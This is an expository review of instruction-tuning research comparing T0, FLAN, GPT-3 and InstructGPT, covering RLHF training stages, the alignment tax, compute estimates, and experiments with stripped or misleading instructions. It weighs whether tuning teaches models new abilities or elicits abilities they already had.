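However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of tuning. GPT-3's developers suspected that its left-to-right processing made it weak at comparing sentences, and T0's T5 encoder does not have that restriction. The encoder can't be the whole explanation, because T5+LM has the same encoder architecture without the tuning and scores near chance on natural language inference (NLI).

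Leaked test questions are unlikely to explain T0's results. Sanh and colleagues searched T5's pretraining text for long runs of words from the test questions. They found 6 of 1,000 ANLI hypotheses and about 5 percent of RTE's, which were mostly short factual sentences. Among the completion datasets, HellaSwag had the highest share, at 9 percent, but T0 did badly on it.

T0 also compares well with FLAN, a model more than ten times its size. T0 does better on CB and RTE, about as well on StoryCloze and COPA, and worse on ANLI and Winogrande.

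### How the wording affected each model

GPT-3's zero-shot scores came from one prompt per dataset, while T0's are medians over several. To test how much the choice of prompt mattered, Sanh and colleagues ran GPT-3 through OpenAI's public interface on RTE with the same ten prompts they had used for T0. One of these was the prompt behind GPT-3's published score of 63.5 percent, but in this test it scored 58.8 percent. The other nine had a median of 52.96 percent, close to random guessing, and an interquartile range of only 1.28 points. T0's median over the ten prompts was 81.2 percent.

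Sanh and colleagues take this as a sign that OpenAI had tuned the published prompt by hand. If so, the main comparison favoured GPT-3, and T0's lead on RTE would have been larger with equal treatment. But the nine prompts are poor evidence of what GPT-3 could do, because they are instructions written for people, and T0 had trained on billions of tokens in that style.

To measure the effect of prompt style more broadly, Wang and colleagues pretrained several models on 168 billion tokens. Before any tuning, they tested the models on T0's prompts and on a second benchmark of 31 datasets with GPT-3's prompts. Most of GPT-3's prompts present the task as a text to continue, without explaining it.

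| Untuned model | T0's prompts (chance 41.7) | GPT-3's prompts (chance 32.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder only, 4.8 billion parameters | 42.4 | 44.2 |
| Encoder-decoder, 11 billion parameters | 41.7 | 39.9 |

Ten of T0's 11 datasets appear in both benchmarks. On each of them, the GPT-3 prompt beat the average T0 prompt for every model, with the largest advantage for untuned decoder-only models. T5+LM's scores in the T0 paper are medians over T0's prompts. The ten RTE prompts included GPT-3's, but a single prompt has little effect on a median. The near-chance medians therefore show that T5+LM could not follow most of T0's prompts, but not how well it could have done with prompts chosen to suit it.

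Prompt wording also hid part of T0's own ability. T0 scored 33.65 percent on HellaSwag, nine points above chance. Wei and colleagues had suggested that instructions are redundant when the task is to finish a text, so Sanh and colleagues removed the instructions and tested the same model again. The score rose to 57.93 percent, level with FLAN's but far below GPT-3's 78.9 percent. The same change made little difference on Winogrande, where T0 scored 62.15 percent without instructions.

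### New kinds of task, and more prompts

BIG-bench is a collection of unusual tests from many research groups. Sanh and colleagues evaluated T0 on 14 of them, using one prompt per test written by the collection's maintainers. The maintainers also supplied results for Google decoder-only models, the largest about six times the size of T0. At least one version of T0 beat all of these models on every test but StrategyQA.

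T0 also beat T5+LM on all 14 tasks, averaging 46.6 against 36.0, but the gains were uneven. Its score rose from 31.0 to 55.4 on logical deduction, which involves working out the order of a set of objects, and from 38.3 to 64.7 on a fact-checking test called Vitamin C. On syllogisms, and on telling true statements from common misconceptions, T0 gained less than two points and stayed near 50 percent. The tuning evidently did little to improve the model's knowledge of facts, since even T0++ answered "yes" when asked whether the earth is flat.

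To test the effect of varied wording, the researchers tuned versions of T0 with fewer prompts per dataset. The medians on the 11 held-out datasets average 43.2 for T5+LM, 57.3 with one prompt per training dataset, 60.0 with an average of 5.7, and 62.5 for the full T0, which had about eight. The full set includes prompts that reverse the task, as some of FLAN's did. Nearly three-quarters of the improvement came with a single prompt per dataset, and the rest came from variety. FLAN gained almost nothing from extra templates. Sanh and colleagues suggest that T0's prompts differed more from one another than FLAN's did.

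Adding datasets had a less regular effect. According to the paper's text, the medians on all five NLI datasets rose as the number of training datasets went from 39 to 49. But in its full table of scores, RTE falls from 81.2 to 65.0 and CB from 78.6 to 71.4 at that step, and both recover at 55 datasets.

### How much less compute T0 used

GPT-3 has 16 times as many parameters as T0, but its training took only about seven to nine times as much compute, because T5, the model T0 is built on, processed more text. T5 was pretrained on about 1 trillion tokens and adapted on another 100 billion, while GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion.

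The rule C ≈ 6ND needs a change for T5. An input token passes through the encoder and an output token through the decoder, so each token uses only about half of the parameters. Wang and colleagues apply the same reasoning when they match an 11-billion-parameter encoder-decoder with a decoder-only model of 4.8 billion. Halving the rule gives

3 × (11 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.6 × 10²² operations.

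GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ operations are 8.7 times as many. Tuning adds only 1 to 2 percent to T0's total.

T5's pretraining count of 1 trillion tokens is uncertain. Wang and colleagues put it at 7.6 times their own 168 billion, or about 1.28 trillion. The figures probably differ because the lower one leaves out output tokens, and this kind of training has about 114 of those for every 512 input tokens. With 1.28 trillion tokens, T0's total rises to 4.5 × 10²² operations, and GPT-3's total is 6.9 times as large. Applying the unhalved rule to 1.1 trillion tokens would reduce that factor to 4.3, but that rule overstates the computation an encoder-decoder needs.

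On any of these assumptions T0 used much less compute than GPT-3, which was not true of FLAN.

### Taught or elicited

T5+LM showed almost no sign of T0's later abilities. It averaged 43.2 over the 11 datasets, while guessing would average 41.7. LaMDA-PT, by contrast, already did well on many tests before it was tuned into FLAN. T0 was tuned on at least 13 billion tokens of labelled tasks, including a large amount of question answering about passages, and a model could learn a good deal about comparing sentences from that.

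Sanh and colleagues lean towards the teaching view. They ask whether explicit training on many tasks can directly produce the generalisation that others credit to pretraining, and they call their method an effective alternative to unsupervised pretraining. They take no position on why prompts help, which researchers later studied using misleading instructions. Sanh and colleagues tuned only models that had already been pretrained on more than a trillion tokens, so their results support task training as an alternative to more pretraining or a larger model, but don't show whether it works without pretraining.

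Someone who thinks tuning draws out abilities a model already has could reply that T5+LM's scores measure little besides its response to unfamiliar prompts. Wang and colleagues' untuned encoder-decoder scored at chance on T0's prompts but seven points above chance on the benchmark that used GPT-3's prompts. ALBERT, with 2 percent of T5's parameters, needed only 32 labelled examples per task to beat few-shot GPT-3 on SuperGLUE, which includes five of T0's 11 datasets. If 32 examples were enough to bring out that ability in ALBERT, T5 very likely already had a good part of the ability T0 later showed.

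*Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern when it compared newly trained models of both designs, from 150 million to 8 billion parameters. Before tuning, the encoder-decoders did badly on zero-shot prompts, much worse than the decoder-only models, though they could make some use of solved examples. After tuning on Google's later Flan collection, the two designs were about level. Zhang and colleagues suspect that inadequate prompting, rather than a lack of ability, caused the poor zero-shot scores. But the tuning was long (190,000 steps of 1,024 examples each), so it could also have taught the encoder-decoders a lot.

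The type of pretraining also affected how much the models gained from the same labelled data. When Wang and colleagues tuned all their models on T0's datasets, the encoder-decoder pretrained to fill in missing text performed best, although such models are unsuited to zero-shot prompts until they are tuned. Tuning cannot account for all of the models' ability, or their results would have been closer. It may still have taught them new tasks, since better pretraining may simply help a model learn such tasks faster.

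A comparison by Google Research is harder to reconcile with the elicitation view. The researchers took T5 and Flan-T5, a family of T5 models that Google tuned in 2022 on the Flan collection, and trained each separately on the labelled data for individual tasks, including tasks left out of the Flan tuning. Flan-T5 learned faster and reached higher scores. On some tasks, usually those with little data, Flan-T5 with no further training beat a T5 trained on the task itself. Training directly on a task should bring out whatever ability a model already has for it, at least when the data are plentiful, so an advantage that survives such training suggests that the broad tuning had added something.

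Pretraining must have supplied most of T0's knowledge of language, and practice on related tasks may well have improved how it compares and reasons about sentences. The T0 paper does not show how much each contributed, because Sanh and colleagues did not test T5+LM with solved examples, with prompts chosen to suit it, or after a small amount of training.

### Whether small models gain from instruction tuning

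FLAN's tuning lowered scores on held-out tasks at 8 billion parameters and below, but Sanh and colleagues report gains at 3 billion. The 3-billion-parameter T0 beat the untuned 11-billion-parameter T5+LM by 12 points on RTE, 20 on COPA and 36 on StoryCloze. However, it stayed at chance on ANLI, Winogrande and WiC, where the larger T0 improved.

Part of the disagreement comes from the baselines. Wei and colleagues tested the untuned LaMDA-PT with GPT-3's prompts, which let it score well above chance on tasks where tuning could then lower its scores. The untuned T5+LM already scored at about chance, so tuning could hardly make it worse. A 3-billion-parameter T5 might have gained less from tuning, or lost on some tasks, if its untuned version had received better prompts.

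Sanh and colleagues offer two other explanations, T5's gap-filling pretraining and the greater variety of their prompts. Wang and colleagues' experiment supports the first. Variety looks less important, because T0 gained most of its improvement with a single prompt per dataset. FLAN's training data were not the obstacle, because a 3-billion-parameter T5 that Google Research tuned on them scored 41.4 percent on the exam questions of Hendrycks and colleagues, nearly four points more than zero-shot GPT-3. The FLAN models' much shorter tuning may also have played a part, but none of these experiments varied only the length of tuning.

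The Flan-T5 results extend to much smaller models. Google Research tuned T5 at five sizes on random selections of 8 to 1,836 tasks and tested the models on the same exam questions, which were excluded from the tuning data. Scores rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tasks. Only the smallest model, with about 60 million parameters, peaked before the full set. The next smallest, with about 220 million, was still improving at 1,836 tasks. The experiment shows that small models benefit from more tuning tasks, but it has no untuned baseline, so it does not measure the whole effect of tuning.

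It also bears on the suggestion that FLAN's smaller models had run out of capacity. On eight tasks that were always part of the tuning, scores peaked at around 200 tuning tasks and then declined, though less for the larger models, so tasks do seem to compete for capacity in a small model. But a model with 220 million parameters could be tuned on more than 1,800 tasks and still improve on new questions, which makes lack of capacity a poor explanation for losses at 8 billion.

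With the full collection, the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 scored 52.4 percent on the exam questions when given solved examples, ahead of few-shot GPT-3 at 43.9 and OPT-IML-Max, an instruction-tuned model with 175 billion parameters, at 47.1. Google Research estimates that about 94 percent of the tasks in OPT-IML's tuning also appear in the Flan collection, so the gap between those two models probably comes more from pretraining, design and the format of the tuning prompts than from the choice of tasks. Changing only the format, by leaving few-shot prompts out of the tuning, lowered Flan-T5's score from 52.4 to 38.7 percent when the test included solved examples, but only from 50.3 to 47.3 when it didn't.

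## InstructGPT: a 1.3-billion-parameter model that raters preferred to GPT-3

OpenAI made InstructGPT by tuning GPT-3, so unlike FLAN and T0, it shares GPT-3's pretraining. Its three versions have 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, and each can be compared with an untuned GPT-3 of the same size and design.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI mainly had people judge models' answers to requests from OpenAI's customers, rather than counting correct answers on held-out tasks. These raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full GPT-3, which has more than 100 times as many parameters. However, the small model scored far lower than GPT-3 on most tests with fixed correct answers.

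### Three stages of training

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to write and rank answers for training, and later to judge the finished models. It chose people who were good at recognising sensitive content and whose rankings agreed with those of its researchers.

| Stage | Training prompts | What the raters supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | A written answer to each prompt |
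| Reward model | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 model outputs for each prompt |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | Nothing further |

In the supervised stage, the researchers trained GPT-3 to reproduce the raters' written answers. Customers seldom sent GPT-3 plain instructions then, so the raters wrote most of the prompts too. Many of these repeated an instruction with different solved examples, so there were fewer distinct tasks than prompts. The answers were short, averaging 38 tokens for raters' prompts and 88 for customers' prompts. Including those kept back for validation, the answers total about 620,000 tokens, the length of five novels.

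The model trained on these answers for 16 passes. It began getting worse at predicting answers it had not trained on after the first pass, but people preferred the versions that had trained for longer.

The reward model is a language model with a different last layer, which outputs a single score for an answer instead of probabilities for the next token. A ranking of K outputs contains "K choose 2" pairs, which is 6 pairs for four outputs and 36 for nine. The researchers trained the reward model to minimise

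loss(θ) = −1/(K choose 2) × E[ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) ]

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the output that the rater ranked higher in a pair, and y_l is the one ranked lower. The reward model, with parameters θ, gives each output a score r, and E is an average over the data. The function σ converts the difference between the two scores into the model's estimated probability that the rater would prefer y_w. If y_w scores 1.5 and y_l scores 0.5, the difference is 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss for that pair is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Dividing by the number of pairs stops prompts with long rankings from dominating the loss.

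In the reinforcement learning stage, InstructGPT wrote answers to customers' prompts and the reward model scored them. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusted InstructGPT's weights in small steps to make high-scoring answers more likely. The full objective, which the researchers call PPO-ptx, is to maximise

objective(φ) = E[ r(x, y) − β log( π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ log π_RL(x) ]

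where φ stands for InstructGPT's parameters. The reward r(x, y) is the score for answer y to prompt x. The logarithm compares the probability of that answer under the current model, π_RL, with its probability under the model from the supervised stage, π_SFT. This penalises the model for drifting far from where it started, since it might otherwise find odd text that the reward model overrates. With β at 0.02, a 100-token answer whose tokens have each become twice as likely costs 0.02 × 100 × log 2, or about 1.4 points of reward.

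The last term is the log probability that the model gives to passages from GPT-3's original training text, not the customers' prompts, weighted by γ, which is set at 27.8. It continues the model's training in ordinary text prediction, which mattered for its test scores.

Ouyang and colleagues trained all three InstructGPT models against the same 6-billion-parameter reward model. They chose that size because it saved compute and because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable. The 1.3-billion-parameter model's improvement therefore depended partly on a model more than four times its size.

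### How the raters compared the models

The test prompts came from customers whose prompts were not used in training. Most had typed them into OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out models, while using an early version of InstructGPT. In a sample of such prompts, nearly half were requests for a piece of writing, such as a story or an advertisement, and another 11 percent were requests for ideas. InstructGPT had been trained on the same kinds of requests from other customers, whereas FLAN and T0 were tested on types of tasks excluded from their tuning.

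For each prompt, raters scored the models' answers from 1 to 7 and said which they preferred. Ouyang and colleagues then calculated how often each model's answers beat those of a common reference, the 175-billion-parameter model from the supervised stage. They chose it because its performance was near the middle of the group. The smallest InstructGPT did better than the full GPT-3 by this measure.

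Raters preferred the smallest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, both when GPT-3 received only the customer's prompt and when the same few-shot prefix was added before every prompt to get it to follow instructions. Two of the researchers competed to find this prefix, each spending an hour with GPT-3. The winning prefix was the one whose answers got the highest scores from the reward model.

Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85 percent of direct comparisons, and to GPT-3 with the prefix in 71 percent. These figures apply only to the largest InstructGPT, not the smallest. Because the tuned and untuned models here have the same size and pretraining, the figures are the paper's cleanest measure of how much tuning improved the output in the raters' judgment.

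The two percentages can be roughly compared using the reward model's formula, which treats the logarithm of the odds as a difference in score. The gap is log(85/15) ≈ 1.73 without the prefix and log(71/29) ≈ 0.90 with it, so a single prefix, found in an hour and used for every kind of request, closed about half of the gap. In the FLAN experiments, examples likewise gave the base model about three-fifths of the improvement that came from tuning. The prefix here was not specific to the task, so a better prompt for each request might have closed more of the gap.

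### Checks on the preference result

InstructGPT might have learned the tastes of its own raters. To check this, OpenAI hired a second group who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original raters. The researchers also divided the original raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models correctly predicted the choices of the remaining group 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for the groups they had trained on. Two raters agreed only about 73 percent of the time, so there was little room to do better. But the second group came from the same two companies as the first, and customers might have judged differently.

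The prompts may also have favored InstructGPT, because customers had written them for one of its early versions. Ouyang and colleagues repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. Many of these gave the model a text to continue. One illustrative example starts a list of baby names with Alfred and Theo and leaves the third line blank. The results barely changed, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse than before.

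This is good evidence that the wording of the prompts doesn't fully explain why raters preferred InstructGPT. GPT-3 may still have been able to write better answers, though. Customers wrote the prompts to get something done, and few of them probably searched for the wording that worked best with GPT-3.

A rater's preference also reflects several qualities at once, including whether the answer follows the request, gets its facts right and reads well. Raters judged that GPT-3 failed to attempt the right task more often than InstructGPT did, and that it more often broke explicit limits, such as a maximum number of paragraphs. Across all model sizes combined, GPT-3 made things up 41 percent of the time on tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, compared with 21 percent for InstructGPT. Later work on imitation models found that raters can also mistake a fluent, confident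 style for substance.

### GPT-3 tuned on the FLAN and T0 data

Ouyang and colleagues also tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 datasets. For T0 they used the larger T0++ mixture, which they cut from 96 million examples to 1 million so that it would be close in size to FLAN's 1.2 million. They saved several versions of each model and kept the one whose answers the reward model scored highest.

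Raters liked the FLAN and T0 versions better than plain GPT-3, and about as much as GPT-3 with the few-shot prefix. They liked both versions slightly less than the model from OpenAI's supervised stage, which was trained on fewer than 13,000 prompts. In direct comparisons, raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78 percent of the time and to the T0 version 79 percent of the time.

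More training on the same data would probably not have helped, because the reward model's scores for the FLAN version stopped rising after about 400,000 examples. Ouyang and colleagues blame the kind of data. Academic datasets favour tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18 percent of customers' requests, while writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent. A model trained to give one-word labels and short answers is poorly prepared to write a short story, even if its base model was trained on thousands of them.

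With the base model held constant, roughly 13,000 well-matched answers helped GPT-3 slightly more than about a million poorly matched ones. This fits easily with the elicitation view, because a model that can already write needs only examples of the right kind of response. Someone who thinks tuning teaches new abilities could reply that a million classification examples don't help a model learn to write stories. For these requests, the million examples from academic datasets helped GPT-3 about as much as a prompt prefix of a page or so, which both views can explain.

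### Preferred, but less able on standard tests

The paper's appendix gives automatic scores for every model size before and after tuning. The table compares the smallest InstructGPT with its base model and the full GPT-3, putting all scores on a scale from 0 to 100. In SST, models judge whether a snippet of a film review is positive or negative. In DROP, SQuADv2 and QuAC, models answer questions about a passage, and the score measures how much the answer's wording overlaps with that of the correct answer.

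| Test | GPT-3 1.3B zero-shot | GPT-3 1.3B few-shot | InstructGPT 1.3B zero-shot | InstructGPT 1.3B few-shot | GPT-3 175B zero-shot | GPT-3 175B few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (best ending) | 54.9 | 55.0 | 55.2 | 55.9 | 78.1 | 79.1 |
| SST (sentiment) | 59.2 | 84.2 | 81.2 | 83.8 | 89.8 | 94.4 |
| WSC (pronouns) | 56.7 | 58.7 | 69.2 | 64.4 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| RTE (NLI) | 52.7 | 58.5 | 53.8 | 54.5 | 56.3 | 61.4 |
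| QuAC (questions in a dialogue) | 32.1 | 36.0 | 35.0 | 39.4 | 42.6 | 45.4 |
| SQuADv2 (reading) | 52.0 | 58.9 | 45.5 | 58.3 | 64.3 | 69.8 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 17.7 | 25.4 | 14.7 | 23.9 | 27.5 | 35.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 30.7 | 31.4 | 25.8 | 27.7 | 38.9 | 39.9 |

The full GPT-3 beats the smallest InstructGPT on all eight tests, both with and without examples. It leads by 23 points on zero-shot HellaSwag, 11 on few-shot DROP and 12 on few-shot translation. Tuning barely changed the small model's ability to pick a sensible ending, which HellaSwag tests, and the full GPT-3's extra parameters helped far more.

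One exception is summarising news articles. The smallest InstructGPT's summaries overlapped slightly more with the reference summaries than the full GPT-3's did, scoring 21.4 against 19.6. Summarising is one of the tasks customers asked for. The larger InstructGPT models improved on GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, but Ouyang and colleagues found that the smallest did slightly worse than the untuned model of its size.

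Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF did more to make models helpful than a hundredfold increase in size. These scores show that the comparison holds for raters' preferences on customers' requests but can't be generalized to overall ability. How much extra size tuning can make up for depends on the task.

### What the small model gained over its own base

The SST row is the clearest example of what the elicitation view predicts. The base model scores 59.2 percent without examples, not much better than a coin toss, and 84.2 percent with 15 solved examples. The tuned model scores 81.2 percent without examples and 83.8 with them. Tuning and examples therefore lead to nearly the same score, and combining them does no better than examples alone. The pattern is similar at 6 billion parameters, where the base model goes from 61.6 to 93.0 percent with examples and the tuned model scores 90.1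 without them.

The tuning probably included some practice at this task. Classification made up 3.5 percent of the prompts in one of the training sets, and Ouyang and colleagues mention sorting tweets by sentiment as an example of an instruction that raters might write. The final InstructGPT did not beat the base model's few-shot score, as it should have if this practice had taught it to recognise sentiment. But the 1.3-billion-parameter model from the supervised stage scored 90.9 with examples, nearly seven points above its base. Either it learned a little about sentiment from the raters' answers, or the base model's 15 examples had not brought out all it could do.

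Across the eight tests, the smallest InstructGPT beats its base model by about three points on average without examples in the prompt. With examples, its gains and losses cancel almost exactly. The elicitation and unequal-testing explanations both predict roughly this pattern, though the model does better than its base on some tests and worse on others.

The largest gain that examples in the prompt don't explain is on WSC, where the tuned model scores 69.2 percent without examples and the base model scores 58.7 percent with them. But the test has 104 questions, so the difference is 11 answers, which could be chance. At 6 billion parameters, tuning lowered the zero-shot WSC score by nearly five points. The QuAC gain is more credible because the tuned model leads by 3.4 points on more than 7,000 questions when both models get examples. QuAC consists of follow-up questions about a passage, similar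 to a conversation with an assistant, so tuning may have taught the model a relevant skill.

The results for the 175-billion-parameter models are less regular. With examples, tuning raises the average by 1.6 points, almost entirely because the score on RTE, the NLI test, rises from 61.4 to 76.5. The RTE baseline was weak, however. Brown and colleagues had got 72.9 percent from few-shot GPT-3 with more examples, and InstructGPT beats that score by less than four points. FLAN and T0 also made their largest gains over few-shot baselines in NLI, which might suggest that tuning teaches models to compare sentences, but InstructGPT's gain is weaker evidence for this because of its low baseline.

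InstructGPT's behaviour in other languages is further evidence for elicitation. At least 96 percent of its tuning data was in English. When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 continued in French with more story assignments, much as it had with the moon landing prompt, while InstructGPT wrote the story in French. The few French prompts in the tuning data could hardly have taught it the language, so it must have learned French in pretraining and applied what it had learned about following requests, mostly from English examples, to French. Ouyang and colleagues chose these prompts to illustrate the behaviour and did not measure how common it was. When asked for the same story in Swedish, InstructGPT wrote it mostly in English.

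### The alignment tax

Some of the small model's scores fell after tuning. Ouyang and colleagues call such losses an "alignment tax", a cost in ability for making a model behave as people want. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a difference between two scores on the same tests:

tax = score before tuning − score after tuning

A positive tax means that the model got worse. The size of the tax depends on whether the prompt includes examples. For the smallest InstructGPT on SQuADv2, it is 6.5 points without examples and 0.5 with them. On DROP, the 175-billion-parameter model loses 12.3 points without examples and 1.9 with them. The most likely reason is that a tuned model answers in its own format, perhaps a full sentence, and the scoring penalizes every extra word. Examples show the model the expected format. A zero-shot score can therefore understate a tuned model's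 ability as well as a base model's.

Reinforcement learning also lowered the models' scores on some benchmarks, and the PPO-ptx objective included pretraining text to reduce this drop. The table gives few-shot scores for the 175-billion-parameter models trained with and without the pretraining text.

| Test | GPT-3 | Reinforcement learning without pretraining text | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
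| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The version fine-tuned without the pretraining text lost a third of its translation score, even when the prompt contained examples. Raters liked the two versions about equally, but they were judging answers to customers' requests, where a large loss of skill at translation or close reading could easily go unnoticed.

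Increasing β, the penalty for drifting from the supervised model, did not solve the problem. In tests on the smallest model, even a value 100 times the default failed to restore the scores on DROP and SQuADv2, and it lowered the reward model's scores for the answers. Training on some of the original pretraining text as well worked much better, though Ouyang and colleagues note that this could also bring back undesirable behaviour found in that text.

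Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the alignment tax depends on model size. They tuned models of up to 52 billion parameters without mixing in pretraining text. The smaller models got worse on a range of standard tests. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no examples (zero-shot) and stayed the same when it contained some. The researchers called this an "alignment bonus". A model that improves only zero-shot has most likely become better at using what it had already learned. Bai and colleagues note that they collected their human feedback with 52-billion-parameter models, so the data may have suited the large models best.

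An alignment tax can appear even when a model's weights do not change. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) reports that small models solved clearly fewer coding problems when a prompt first presented them as helpful, honest and harmless assistants, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters solved more. Part of the tax on small models may therefore come from difficulty handling the prompt's format.

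RLHF made almost no difference to the exam scores of GPT-4, a much stronger model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an average of 73.7 percent for the base model and 74.0 percent after RLHF. The multiple-choice prompts included solved examples with explanations, which would have given the base model much of the help it needed.

Later work has found ways to reduce the alignment tax but has not shown that it always disappears. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), the tax grew as the reward rose, and the best remedy was to average the weights from before and after RLHF. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar trade-off in a reasoning model, which lost more of its general ability under the training that made it safer. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which added alignment data during pretraining,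 found an average loss of 2 to 4 points. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats the tax as dependent on the training and the test, and does not assume that it is unavoidable.

### OpenAI's argument from compute

OpenAI's argument that tuning "unlocks" existing abilities rests on how little compute and data it used compared with pretraining. The compute figures are in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Pretraining the full GPT-3 took 3,640 of these, the supervised stage 4.9, and training the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT 60, so

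60 / 3,640 ≈ 1.6 percent.

That share is small only because GPT-3's pretraining was so large. Brown and colleagues report that pretraining took 55 petaflop/s-days for the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 and 27.5 for the 1.3-billion-parameter version. The compute used to tune the largest InstructGPT could therefore have pretrained the smallest one twice. Since that much compute can teach a small model English from scratch, it could in principle teach a larger model many new skills.

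Most of the 60 petaflop/s-days probably taught InstructGPT nothing new, however. Ouyang and colleagues used eight passages of pretraining text for each of 256,000 answers in the reinforcement learning stage. If each passage filled the model's window of 2,048 tokens, they came to about 4.2 billion tokens, and the rule C ≈ 6ND gives

6 × (174.6 × 10⁹) × (4.2 × 10⁹) ≈ 4.4 × 10²¹ operations,

or 51 petaflop/s-days. The researchers report that this text doubled the training time, which suggests a share closer to half. In either case, a large part of the compute went into rehearsing what GPT-3 had already learned. This makes OpenAI's conclusion more plausible than its own figure does, but it also shows that compute is a poor measure of how much a model learns.

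A model can also learn something important from very little text. Brief training on a few lines could teach it the key to a cipher it had never encountered, allowing it to read messages it couldn't read before. The important quantity is the amount of information that tuning added to what the weights already contained, and researchers have since tried to measure it directly.

Comparing tuning compute with pretraining compute leaves out another source of information for the smallest InstructGPT, which is its reward model. The reward model began as a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3, whose pretraining took about 139 petaflop/s-days, five times as much as that of the model it scored. Each score is a single number, but the small model received 256,000 of them, and some of the larger model's information about good answers could have passed to it through these scores.

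In *What's actually going on in the "mind" of the model*, a question on the forum LessWrong, rpglover64 (2023) proposed a more direct test, which is to take an answer from the tuned model and look for a prompt that gets the same answer from the base model. Another user, Jozdien, replied that base GPT-3 already follows instructions if the prompt marks out a question and an answer, and that very good prompting might come close to the tuned model's results. In the raters' judgement, OpenAI's few-shot prefix, found in an hour-long search, closed about half the gap between the base model and the tuned one.

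## Tuning on stripped or misleading instructions

Each example in an instruction-tuning set has an instruction, usually an input, and an answer. A model might learn from all of these or mainly from what the answers look like. Several researchers have tested this by removing or corrupting the instructions. If doing so makes little difference, the benefit of tuning can't come mainly from teaching the model what instructions mean.

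### Instructions reduced to a list of answers

In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) tuned a 770-million-parameter version of T5+LM, the base model behind T0, on some tasks from NatInst-V2 and tested it on others. The dataset has more than 800 English tasks, each with a written definition and solved examples.

One experiment replaced the task definitions with lists of permitted answers. For example, one task asks which of two sentences makes a short story incoherent, and its definition became "Label: 1. Label: 2." For tasks that call for free text, the experiment removed the definition entirely. Models tuned and tested this way did almost as well as models given the full definitions, whether they had 10 training examples per task or 800.

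In another experiment, Kung and Peng kept the definitions but gave each training prompt a solved example whose answer had the right form but was wrong. This made almost no difference with up to 50 training examples per task. With 200, the model trained with correct solved examples did slightly better.

Both experiments left useful information about the task in the prompt. Prompts with stripped definitions still had two correct examples, and prompts with a misleading example still had the full definition. The results therefore show only that a definition adds little once a model has two good examples, not that models ignore instructions. Misleading examples also lowered scores when Kung and Peng used them at test time. The worst losses were on analogies such as "soda : can. water : ?", where the example shows which relation to apply.

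### How format alone can raise a score

On the classification tasks, the untuned model gave a permitted answer 27 percent of the time and exactly matched the correct answer 12.78 percent of the time. After tuning on a single example per task, it gave a permitted answer 97 percent of the time and scored 43 percent, about what random choice among the permitted answers would score (42.6 percent).

The story task shows how this can happen. Exact-match scoring accepts only "1" or "2", so

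score = share of answers in the right format × share of those that are correct.

Suppose a base model outputs just "1" or "2" for 4 stories out of 100, and for the rest continues the story or writes something like "The second sentence makes no sense." If it is guessing, it gets about 2 of the 4 right and scores about 2 percent. Tuning then teaches it to always output one of the two numbers. It now scores about 50 percent by guessing, a gain of 48 points, even though it understands the stories no better.

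Suppose that the base model could pick out the incoherent sentence 90 percent of the time but usually answered in a full sentence. It would start at about 4 percent, nearly as low as the guesser, and the same training in format would raise it to 90. Learning a format can therefore reveal a real ability or just let a model guess in a form that can be marked correct, and only the score after tuning distinguishes the two cases.

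Kung and Peng's model seems to be guessing. Dividing its score by the share of its answers in the correct format gives the accuracy of those answers, which was 47 percent before tuning (12.78 / 27) and 44 percent after tuning on one example per task (43 / 97). The small drop means little, because the untuned model may have used the correct format mostly on easier tasks, but there is no sign of improvement. Unequal testing best explains the 30-point gain.

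With 200 examples per task, the score rose to 52 percent, more than nine points above guessing. The gain above guessing needs another explanation. With hundreds of tasks, 200 examples each is enough data either to elicit an ability or to teach one. A theoretical paper, *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), describes the same sequence, in which a model learns a format from a few examples because the format contains little information, but needs more examples to learn what to answer.

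Format cannot explain T0's main results in the same way, because they were scored by rank classification. This method compares only the permitted answers, so T0's gains started from chance rather than from near zero. When Kung and Peng tested T0 on their own classification tasks, it scored 34 percent, below random guessing, because over a third of its answers were not on the permitted list. When they restricted its output to the list, it scored 51 percent.

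### Prompts that ask for something else

In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (2021), Webson and Pavlick wrote more than 30 templates for NLI. Some asked the right question, some asked a different one, such as whether the text was sports news, and some put an irrelevant remark between the two sentences.

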